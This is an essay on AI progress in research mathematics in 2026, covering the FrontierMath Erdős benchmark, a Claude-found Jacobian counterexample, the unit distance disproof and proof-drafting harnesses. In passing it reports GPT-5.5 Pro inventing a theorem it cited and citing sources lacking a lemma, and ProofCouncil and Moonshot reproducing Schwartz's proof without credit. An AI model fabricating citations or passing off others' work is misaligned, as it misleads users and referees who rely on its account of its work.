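Bloom has criticised using his site to measure AI progress. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, importance and how much work people have put into them. In practice, the label "open" used to mean little more than that a mathematician had searched for a published solution and not found one. He writes that many of the problems AI solved had been obscure and forgotten until the site made them popular, and that straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

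The number of solved Erdős problems mostly measures how many neglected questions standard methods could answer. This is useful to someone trying to prove a research lemma, since the lemma may be such a question, but it is little evidence of how models would do on problems that specialists have worked on for years.

Bloom makes an exception for Problems 90, 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had already led to many papers and partial results, and he calls it a watershed that AI solved them. He roughly estimates in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that, by August 2026, AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he would choose for a serious test.

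### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built that test. To prevent unreported failures, they fixed the list of problems before running any model and reported the result for every problem. To address the remaining objections, they gave every model the same problems and budget, and ran it without human guidance in a harness whose code is public. The problems were open in August 2026, so no model trained on earlier material can have seen a solution.

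Bloom chose from the 652 open problems on his site, requiring that a proof or disproof be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He set no upper limit on difficulty. By contrast, Tsoukalas and colleagues took whatever Erdős statements volunteers had already written in Lean, 353 in all. Bloom admits that his choice is personal. Seven of the problems he chose, for example, concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all the sums of two members are different), a favourite topic of his and of Erdős.

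The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Three of the conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each value.

Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the model can prove either the statement or its negation. Every task can therefore be completed in principle, unless Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute the conjecture. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if its statement is identical to the official one, it assumes no extra axioms, and Lean's kernel verifies the whole proof again on a different computer from the one the model used. The model has no internet access, but it can run programs, use a computer algebra system and search an offline collection of 476,000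 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

#### The two results

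Astra proved the conjecture in Problem 126. Take a set $A$ of $n$ positive whole numbers and let $S(A)$ be the set of primes that divide at least one sum of two different members. For $A = \{1, 3, 5\}$ the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so $S(A) = \{2, 3\}$. In their first joint paper, in 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that $S(A)$ has at least $c\log n$ members for some constant $c > 0$. Erdős later asked for a proof that its size grows faster than $\log n$. Astra's strongest argument gives

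$$|S(A)| \ge c\sqrt{n},$$

which is far more than he asked for. The attempt that counted towards the score cost $247 and took 16 hours.

Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, and a graph is bipartite if two colours are enough. Suppose that every $n$-node part of an infinite graph becomes bipartite after the deletion of at most $f(n)$ edges, where $f(n)$ grows without limit. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still have an infinite chromatic number, however slowly $f$ grew. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if $f$ grows slowly enough. The work took 15 hours and cost $218.

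Bloom describes the arguments for both problems as elementary. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but this format favours elementary arguments because Mathlib already contains most of what they need.

#### How to read a score of 3%

Astra settled two of the 68 problems, or 3%. If we treat Bloom's list as a sample of similar problems, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, and a model that solved none could still have a true rate of about 5%. On the totals alone, Astra's lead over the other four models could be luck. Astra settled both problems again every time Epoch repeated the attempt, which is better evidence that the lead is real. At $300 per attempt, a 3% success rate means each settled problem costs about $10,000.

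Astra was able to spend more than the fixed budget because Epoch's harness undercharged it. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the harness used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Epoch later recalculated every cost and found that the failed attempts had cost between $545 and $572. It also refused to count Problem 1, which Astra disproved in the same run for $405. The correction keeps the comparison with the other models fair, but Astra had paced its work for a larger budget than the one Epoch judged it by. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

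The scores probably also understate what the models can do in mathematics. The test requires both an argument and its formalisation in Lean. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while formalising it, especially if the argument relies on a standard theorem that is missing from Mathlib, which the model must then prove too. The unit distance result is an extreme case. The prose proof takes 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because of one deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. A model with the same idea but only $300 to spend would probably have scored zero.

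Partial results also score zero. Adamczewski and Bloom concede, for example, that their test would give a model no credit for showing that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved question about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Mathematicians would often regard the matter as closed for the time being after such a result.

It is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from Lean and how much from the mathematics. In October GPT-6 Astra proved seven of First Proof's ten lemmas in prose. Bloom's problems are much harder than those lemmas, and specialists have failed to solve most of them for decades, so the score would probably be much lower even without formalisation. The First Proof result is more relevant to someone with an ordinary lemma, and the 3% is closer to the chance of success with a well-known conjecture.

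#### After the first run

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. This total combines Epoch's benchmark runs, its extra attempts with larger budgets, and solutions found elsewhere, so it is not a benchmark score. Many of the solutions were published together in OpenAI's October release. No one has published the cost of those solutions or shown that a public model could find them under Epoch's rules.

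The 17 solutions show that at least a quarter of the 68 problems could be solved within about two months, so the 3% score seems to reflect the limits of one model making one attempt with $300 more than the difficulty of the problems. The solutions also shorten the test's useful life, because later models may have trained on them. All the models that Epoch had evaluated by then had training data ending in June 2026 or earlier, so their scores are safe from contamination. Epoch plans to leave out problems whose solutions later models may have seen when it compares those models. If every model in a comparison had trained on all 17 solutions, only 51 problems would remain, and they would be harder on average than the original 68.

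### Answers that a program can check

A test of open problems doesn't need Lean if each answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial with unusual properties. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* launch post says that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the problems are sorted into tiers of significance on the advice of mathematicians, and that the collection is meant to show what share of attempted problems models solve, which announcements leave out. HorizonMath, from an academic team, has 101 problems of the same kind.

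Most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement. Neither of Astra's two results would have fitted. The checking programs are another weak point. Somebody has to write one for each problem in Epoch's collection, and some provide only strong numerical evidence that an answer is correct. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems whose programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

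When the object can be checked exactly, though, the evidence is as good as a formal proof and much easier to read. The best example so far, which did not come from a benchmark, is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it on 19 July 2026 and stated that he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

#### The Jacobian conjecture

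A polynomial map takes $n$ complex numbers and returns $n$ others, each given by a polynomial. One example with $n=2$ is

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y),$$

which has the inverse $(x, y) \mapsto (x - y^2,\; y)$, also a polynomial map. The Jacobian determinant of a map is built from its partial derivatives and describes, roughly, how much the map stretches volume near each point. Here it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

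*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that, by the chain rule, every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is a non-zero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

Alpöge's map, as given in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(f_1,f_2,f_3)$. With $u$ as shorthand for $1+xy$, the three polynomials are

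$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2,\\
f_2 &= y + 3x\left(u^2 z + (3u+1)\,y^2\right),\\
f_3 &= x\left(2 - 3xy - x^2 z\right).
\end{aligned}$$

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the determinant from the nine partial derivatives. Every term that contains a variable cancels, leaving $-2$, so the map satisfies the condition. The calculation is tedious by hand but routine for a computer algebra system.

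The second step is to show that the map has no inverse, and for that it is enough to find two points with the same image. Alpöge's example has three:

$$\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right),\quad \left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right),\quad \left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right).$$

For the first point, $x=y=0$ and $u=1$, so $f_1 = z = -\tfrac14$ and the other two values are 0. For the second, $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $u$ and $3u+1$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and

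$$f_1 = -\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14.$$

Substituting into $f_2$ and $f_3$ gives 0 again, and the same calculation works for the third point. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send $\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$ to all three points at once.

Readers can accept this without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, or knowing how they found the map. What the result shows about Claude is much less certain. We can't tell from the three formulas how many other conjectures Alpöge had tried, what the search cost or how far he guided it, so Tao's first three objections apply in full. Claude Fable 5, the model he credited, settled none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but the two results are compatible. The map is a single success from an unknown number of attempts in a different field, with no Lean proof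 required, while the FrontierMath Erdős result is a complete record of attempts made under a small budget.

#### Where the conjecture stands

Mathematicians quickly treated the matter as settled in three dimensions. Tao published a digest of the counterexample on 21 July, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites. Before the end of the month, *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (Huq-Kuruvilla, 2026) modified the map to refute a related conjecture over number systems in which $1+1=0$. The original conjecture is also false in every dimension above three, since one can extend the counterexample by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

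*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* now offers a more natural way to look for such a map. It starts from the polynomial $x + x^2y$, which factors as $x(1+xy)$. No component of an invertible polynomial map can factor like this, because the inverse would turn it into a single variable, which cannot be factored. If two more polynomials make the Jacobian determinant a non-zero constant, the three together must be a counterexample.

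The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that it holds there for maps of degree up to 100, so any counterexample must have a higher degree. There may be no counterexample, in which case every model, however good, would fail a benchmark task that asked for one. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable.

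## How models adapt known techniques

Bloom wrote that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Mathematicians work the same way much of the time, though people often make this remark to play a result down. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France, writes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics consists of putting together existing knowledge and proof techniques.

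If he were wrong, most lemmas in published papers would need at least one step without precedent, and a system that could only apply, combine and transfer existing methods would rarely prove one, however much it had read. First Proof's June test offers a rough check, since its problems were meant to need a nonstandard insight. At least six of the contributors' ten statements about their own proofs describe an argument built on a specific earlier technique or theorem, so adaptation is common even among problems picked for their novelty. It can also be very hard, since every system failed on Problem 4, which is one of the six. Guth's proof for that problem takes a known technique linking topology to differential forms and applies it to a new kind of situation.

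### Four grades of adaptation

It helps to separate four things that people call "using known methods".

- A routine modification keeps an existing proof and changes a parameter, an estimate or one component. Anyone who knows the proof well would expect the change to work.
- A transfer carries the structure of a proof over to an analogous setting, for example from groups to algebras. Each step needs a new justification there, and some steps may fail.
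- An import brings in a tool from a distant field, one that people working on the problem don't normally use.
- A new idea is a step for which nobody can find a precedent, so the label is always provisional.

Experts often disagree about which of these describes a given proof, partly because they have read different things. An idea that looks new to one specialist may look like a transfer to another. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days to find the example that solves Problem 1 of the June batch, but one referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain papers by Turetsky and others could have found it in a few hours.

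Most proofs also look more natural once somebody has explained them. Whether a proof resembles an earlier one depends on the level of detail, since nearly every proof does when described loosely enough and hardly any do in full detail.

Gowers proposes a way to make the question more precise in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians discuss a proof by an OpenAI model. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need in order to reconstruct it. If the hints take up $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

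$$2^k + t.$$

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possible hint sequences. That number grows from four for two yes-or-no hints to about a million for twenty. Gowers admits that the measure is informal and that a very surprising hint should count for more than its length. The measure also depends on which expert one has in mind, but two people who disagree about a proof can at least compare their lists of hints.

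### Nathanson's sumsets

In spring 2026 Gowers looked for questions that were officially open but had probably received little attention. He took some from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson and gave them to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

For a set $A$ of $k$ whole numbers, the sumset $A+A$ contains every sum of two members, including each member added to itself. It has at least $2k-1$ elements and at most $k(k+1)/2$. For $k=4$, the evenly spaced set $\{0,1,2,3\}$ has 7 different sums, while the 10 sums of $\{0,1,4,6\}$ are all different. The sets $\{0,1,2,4\}$ and $\{0,1,3,4\}$ give the sizes in between, 8 and 9. Nathanson proved that for every $k$, every size between the two extremes occurs for some set of $k$ whole numbers from 0 to $2^k-1$. He asked whether this remains true with smaller numbers.

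ChatGPT answered after 17 minutes and 5 seconds with a construction whose largest member grows only like $k^2$. In Gowers's reading, its proof and Nathanson's build the set from the same parts. One part is evenly spaced and produces few sums, and another is a Sidon set, in which all the sums are different. Changing the proportions gives every number of sums in between, with a single extra number for fine adjustment. Nathanson's Sidon set consists of powers of two, and ChatGPT replaced it with a denser one.

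Powers of two have different sums because each is larger than all the earlier ones combined, but this also makes them grow exponentially. Erdős and Turán found a much more compact construction. For an odd prime $p$, take the $p$ numbers

$$a_i = 2pi + r_i \qquad (i = 0, 1, \dots, p-1),$$

where $r_i$ is the remainder of $i^2$ on division by $p$. For $p=11$ this gives

$$0,\ 23,\ 48,\ 75,\ 93,\ 113,\ 135,\ 159,\ 185,\ 202,\ 221.$$

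All eleven members of the Erdős–Turán set are below $2p^2 = 242$, while the first eleven powers of two run from 1 to 1,024. With 101 members, the Erdős–Turán set stays below 20,402, but the powers of two reach $2^{100}$, which has 31 digits.

No two sums coincide because the value of $a_i + a_j$ determines the pair $i,j$. The remainders $r_i$ and $r_j$ add up to less than $2p$, so dividing $a_i + a_j$ by $2p$ gives $i+j$ as the quotient and $r_i+r_j$ as the remainder. The value of $r_i+r_j$ gives $i^2+j^2$ modulo $p$. Together with $i+j$, this determines $ij$ modulo $p$, and hence the pair.

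The largest member must grow at least quadratically with the number of members, $k$. If the members are whole numbers between 0 and $N$, all $k(k+1)/2$ sums lie between 0 and $2N$. That range contains $2N+1$ whole numbers, so the sums can all be different only if $2N+1 \ge k(k+1)/2$, which makes $N$ at least about $k^2/4$.

Replacing one Sidon set with another is a routine change, and dense Sidon sets are well known. But Nathanson wrote his proof as an induction, which makes the Sidon set hard to see. Gowers thinks the replacement becomes obvious only after one describes the construction differently, and he says it is very hard to tell whether ChatGPT did that.

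### Rajagopal's geometric series

Gowers then asked about sums of $h$ members instead of two. For these sums, Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked out which sizes are possible when $k$ is large, using sets whose members grow exponentially with $k$.

ChatGPT first reduced the growth from exponential in $k$ to exponential in $k^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ above ½. Rajagopal considered this a routine modification of his work. ChatGPT then reduced the growth to a polynomial in $k$. Rajagopal judged the idea behind that step original and clever, and wrote that he would have been proud to find it himself in a week or two.

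Some of Rajagopal's building blocks are geometric series such as

$$S = \{0, 1, 4, 16, 64, \dots\}.$$

Sums of four members of $S$ are all different, except for coincidences like $1+1+1+1 = 4+0+0+0$, which arise because each number is four times the one before. The proof requires a controlled number of these coincidences, but a chain of numbers that quadruple at each step grows exponentially.

ChatGPT broke the chain into separate pairs:

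$$G = \{0,\ u_1, \dots, u_r,\ 4u_1, \dots, 4u_r\}.$$

Each pair still produces one coincidence, $u_i+u_i+u_i+u_i = 4u_i+0+0+0$. The $u_i$ come from a set with no other coincidences among short sums, and such sets exist with members of only polynomial size. $G$ has about half as many coincidences as a geometric series with the same number of members, which is enough. Most of the remaining proof follows Rajagopal's, with $G$ and a similar set in place of his series.

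The resulting bound is far from sharp. Rajagopal calculates it as roughly $k^{10h^3}$, while the lower bound is about $k^h$. For $h=3$, the exponents are 270 and 3.

ChatGPT took just under two hours to produce the two improvements, including about 79 minutes writing them up as preprints. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* repeats Gowers's statement that his own mathematical contribution was zero. That seems right about Gowers, but Rajagopal also helped. He writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets existed that behaved like his geometric series but contained only numbers of polynomial size. He had no idea how to construct such sets, but his question specified which component to replace and what the replacement had to do, which is a substantial hint by Gowers's own measure.

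Gowers says the result would be a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis, and stresses that it relies heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. The journal Discrete Analysis assesses it similarly in its note on Rajagopal's paper, *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*. Rajagopal read the argument and called it almost certainly correct.

### Translating Schwartz's proof

Problem 2 of the June batch tested almost nothing but transfer. You make a Möbius band by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that a strip of width 1 must be longer than $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, to form one. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved this after working on it on and off for about four years.

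For the test, Schwartz changed the material. The band now consists of flat triangles. When each triangle is placed in space, its side on the band's boundary gets shorter and the two sides that cross the band get longer. The task is to prove that $\sqrt3$ is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply, because it is about paper, which bends without changing lengths. A solver has to recognise that his proof is relevant and rebuild it for triangles that change shape.

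To show that the band can't be shorter than $\sqrt3$, he finds two straight segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, at right angles and without overlapping. He then compares the lengths this arrangement requires with the length of the strip. He shows that bands only slightly longer than $\sqrt3$ exist by constructing them.

ProofCouncil, Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro all passed by translating the first half into the new setting. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's answer follows Schwartz's paper line by line in places and uses his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but doesn't cite him. Moonshot's answer uses the same labels and doesn't cite him either. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background to the second half. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's answer immediately if a person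 had submitted it. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem directly to the new maps, where the theorem isn't valid, and failed.

The mathematics in the three translations was sound, so the missing credit doesn't weaken them as evidence that models can transfer a proof, but it makes them look more original than they are to anyone who hasn't read Schwartz. ProofCouncil's second half contained an original construction, a band made from just six triangles, which surprised the referees. Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro instead approximated a known smooth band with triangles.

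Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. No system produced one for the lower bound.

#### A transfer that no system completed

Problem 10 also required adapting a known result to a new setting. Ding and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli had proved a statement about groups in 2024, and the task was to prove its analogue for von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro found a workable strategy, but neither properly proved the technical steps, and no system passed.

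The new setting may explain the difference. Schwartz's version is self-contained and needs only elementary geometry. In Problem 10, the new setting is much more technical than the old one. Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, who contributed the problem, warned that some arguments about groups fail for von Neumann algebras. The result fits the referees' complaint that the systems were careful with routine steps and vague about hard ones, though two problems are too few to establish a rule.

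#### Different routes

The systems didn't always follow the human proof, as ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 showed. Problem 9 asks for a family of objects that certain coefficients count. The three successful systems each found a different family, and none matched the contributors'. Yet GPT-5.5 Pro's answer clearly used a known trick from earlier work by John Lentfer, one of the two contributors, without citing it at that point.

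Problem 3 called for a known theorem from the literature, and all four systems missed it. The contributors had noticed that their inequality about random sums would follow from the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. A theorem by Pokrovskiy proves part of that conjecture, which is enough to cover all sufficiently small probabilities. ProofCouncil reduced the problem to a colouring criterion that is, after a trivial rescaling, an instance of the same conjecture. But it didn't recognise the conjecture and so never used Pokrovskiy's theorem, even though the relevant literature was available to it.

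### The unit distance counterexample

An unreleased model produced the most famous example so far of importing a known technique. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ such pairs.

A square grid does better if we shrink it by the right amount. Since $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, and we may swap the two coordinates or change their signs, each grid point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, except near the edge. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns that distance into 1. Numbers with even more representations as a sum of two squares give more neighbours, and Erdős showed that in this way one gets about

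$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $c>0$. The exponent is above 1, but it sinks towards 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, from 1984, is of order $n^{4/3}$.

OpenAI (2026) describes the internal model that disproved this conjecture in May as a general-purpose reasoning model. It says the model was not trained specifically for mathematics or placed in a harness to search for proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the first version of the proof in a single attempt, and people at OpenAI then improved the exposition with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

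#### How the construction works

We can see the grid's weakness by writing its points as Gaussian integers, which are numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i^2=-1$. Here 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 as $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. For each of these primes we can choose either factor, and each choice doubles the number of neighbours, which gives $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$. To double the number again we need another prime, such as 17, which lengthens the distance and so requires a larger grid.

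The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In suitable extensions of the Gaussian integers, a single prime splits into $f$ pairs of factors, which gives $f$ choices instead of one. Such extensions exist with $f$ as large as we like. The numbers in such a system form a lattice in $2f$-dimensional space. The construction projects the lattice points in a bounded region onto the plane.

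Alon and colleagues give a simplified version, in which $n$, the number of points, is at most $B^f$ and the number of unit distances is at least $\tfrac12 C^f$. Here $B$ and $C$ are constants with $C > B$, so the number of unit distances is at least

$$\tfrac12\, n^{\log C/\log B}.$$

The exponent is a fixed number greater than 1, however large $f$ becomes, and the conjecture is false.

The proof needed infinitely many number systems in which the chosen primes split completely and the lattice doesn't become too sparse as $f$ grows. Golod and Shafarevich had developed the theory behind such systems decades earlier, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control which primes split in them. The model also had to show that enough of the choices correspond to actual numbers of absolute value 1, and its argument closely resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Coding theorists had long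 used similar lattices, but letting $f$ grow without limit was new in a problem about points in the plane.

Specialists could easily have tried this and given up. Will Sawin of Princeton explains that any single number system, kept fixed while the set of points grows, gives the same rate as Erdős's grid. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of ever larger systems to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample among number systems of limited size. He also thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

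#### What people added

The original proof gave no explicit exponent. With the numbers Alon and colleagues chose, the exponent exceeds 1 by about $6\times10^{-38}$. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) raised the excess to 0.014. If we ignore constant factors, his bound doubles the number of unit distances per point once $n$ has 22 digits, while the earlier bound needs about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. Among other changes, he dropped the requirement that the primes split completely, which makes suitable number systems easier to find.

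Mathematicians soon applied the idea to the sum-product conjecture, which says that any set of $n$ numbers has close to $n^2$ different sums or close to $n^2$ different products. For example, the numbers 1 to $n$ have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the powers of two. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) shows that there are sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most $n^{2-c}$, where $c$ can be about 0.00000087. The original question, about whole numbers, is still open.

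Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number systems of large degree. They discussed their ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested a short proof of one lemma, but the main ideas were almost entirely human. The technique that OpenAI's model had brought in was now a known method that people were adapting. However, Sawin found serious obstacles to extending it to unit distances in three dimensions and to the related problem of counting different distances.

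A harness built on a public model may have found the same route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The developers say the harness independently found the central structure of OpenAI's proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro was public before OpenAI's announcement, so it probably wasn't trained on the proof. But the developers already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem, and they say only that the draft was "pursuing" a bound of the right form.

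### Two inferences that fail

The unit distance proof suggests that a model can do real research largely by recombining known ideas. Nearly all the proof's ingredients were in the literature, yet Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Some people don't count such work as real research, but that standard would also exclude a good deal of respected human work.

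A weaker version of the argument is more plausible: recombination solves some kinds of problem more easily than others. Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Finding this counterexample seems to require only a few hints, starting with looking for a counterexample and generalising the standard construction. Sawin added a third, to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small, though he thought an expert might need more hints. Gowers guesses that Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a bound on the number of different distances would have needed many more. Bloom adds that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have introduced powerful new geometric tools, which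 the counterexample does not.

That comparison describes models in May 2026, and Gowers acknowledges that it is partly speculation. He bet that models would soon solve many problems for which it is harder to argue that the solution was just easier than expected.

An expert's surprise at a proof doesn't show that it goes beyond known methods. Rajagopal wrote that ChatGPT's use of sets without coincidences was, as far as he could tell, completely original. He knows his own problem better than anyone, but the idea could still have a precedent in another area of combinatorics. The sets themselves were already known. Singer constructed such sets in 1938, as did Bose and Chowla in 1963. Gowers observes that when a model's argument looks clever, closer inspection often turns up precedents.

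Experts who read the unit distance proof also described it differently. Arul Shankar saw "original ingenious ideas", while Bloom saw a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. Both descriptions can be right. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine commentators, combining their expertise, would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if they had had a reason to look for one. If she is right, known methods were enough to produce the proof, even though it surprised almost everyone.

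One striking case of a model importing a technique is also poor evidence that it can do so reliably because, as Wood points out, readers don't see the failed attempts. The four systems that missed the connection in Problem 3 are useful evidence of such failures.

### Signs that known methods may be enough

The cases above suggest some signs of whether a model will succeed in adapting a known technique to a given lemma, though each is based on only a few examples.

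- A close relative of the statement has a published proof, and the new setting is no more technical than the old one. Problem 2 fits this description and Problem 10 doesn't.
- A bound looks wasteful, and one component causes the waste. Nathanson's powers of two were convenient for an induction, but the question about small numbers called for something denser.
- A single construction would settle the matter. All four systems solved Problem 7, where the answer was a counterexample. If most people have been trying to prove a statement, it is worth asking the model to refute it.
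- You can state the missing step as a narrow question, as Rajagopal did, even if you have no idea how to answer it.
- The people who know the problem and the people who know the likely tools rarely talk to each other. Bloom thinks this partly explains why nobody found the unit distance construction earlier, since it took someone who was seriously trying to disprove the conjecture and also knew the relevant number theory.

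It is a bad sign if the statement would imply, or closely resembles, a conjecture that specialists have failed to prove. The contributors of Problem 3 suspect that proving their inequality for every $p$ up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the full Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A model's answer can hide this difficulty. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 3 relied on a lemma and cited the literature for it. The cited sources don't contain the lemma, and a slightly weaker version of it is an open conjecture.

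One failed run is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *Even more on AI and math* describes two open problems in theoretical computer science that its author posted in 2015. When he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on them, it made only partial progress. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell later sent him a solution to the first problem, generated by the same model.

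## Building a harness that drafts, criticises and revises proofs

A harness automates the checking and re-prompting that Ernest Ryu did by hand. It uses more computation than a single query, so it is worth using only if it does better than one prompt to the strongest available model at its highest effort setting.

### A single prompt

First Proof tested a model without a harness in June. Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI supplied a prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Abouzaid and colleagues used it for all ten problems. The prompt presents the problem as a research-level question and asks for a complete and rigorous proof, with every intermediate statement either proved or carefully cited. It tells the model to work very hard and not to return until the proof is complete. It also asks for a LaTeX document, arranged in lemmas and theorems, that meets the standards of the mathematical literature. The nine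 replies that the organisers timed took about 39 minutes each on average.

The prompt contains no hints about any particular problem, so anyone can reuse it, but the model may not follow it. Despite instructions to cite carefully, GPT-5.5 Pro invented the theorem that its answer to Problem 4 depended on. In its answer to Problem 8, it replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph citing well-known works unrelated to the claim. The prompt also gives the model no option of admitting failure. A user who would rather have no proof than a wrong one should add that option.

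A strong enough model may need only a prompt. According to thezvi, OpenAI's unreleased model mostly needed just one for each result the company published in October. For public models from the spring of 2026, a prompt alone sometimes wasn't enough. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, gave GPT-5.5 Pro two problems in probability, five times each, and all ten answers left out essential steps. Their open-source harness, also called QED, solved both, one of them with the ordinary GPT-5.5 instead of Pro. The comparison favours QED, though, because An and colleagues chose the two problems from among its successes.

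### The parts of a harness

Developers have extended the basic loop of drafting, criticism and revision, mostly to prevent particular mistakes.

A harness can also write several drafts in parallel, since a single draft commits it to one approach. QED can have up to three coding agents write drafts at once, using Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It can also ask the models to propose strategies before any of them starts writing. Ansatz, the harness that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues developed at UCLA, typically ran five workers that shared their intermediate results.

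A harness can also split the problem into lemmas, which are easier to check and repair than one long argument, but proving every lemma may not prove the original statement. To prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$, one could prove divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. This works because 2 and 3 have no common factor other than 1. Proving divisibility by 4 and by 6 would not prove divisibility by 24, since 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. Ansatz therefore makes combining the lemmas a separate task, which must be completed before the plan counts as complete. If a worker replaces the target $P$ with another statement $Q$, a proof of $Q$ counts only once the harness has also accepted a proof that $Q$ implies $P$.

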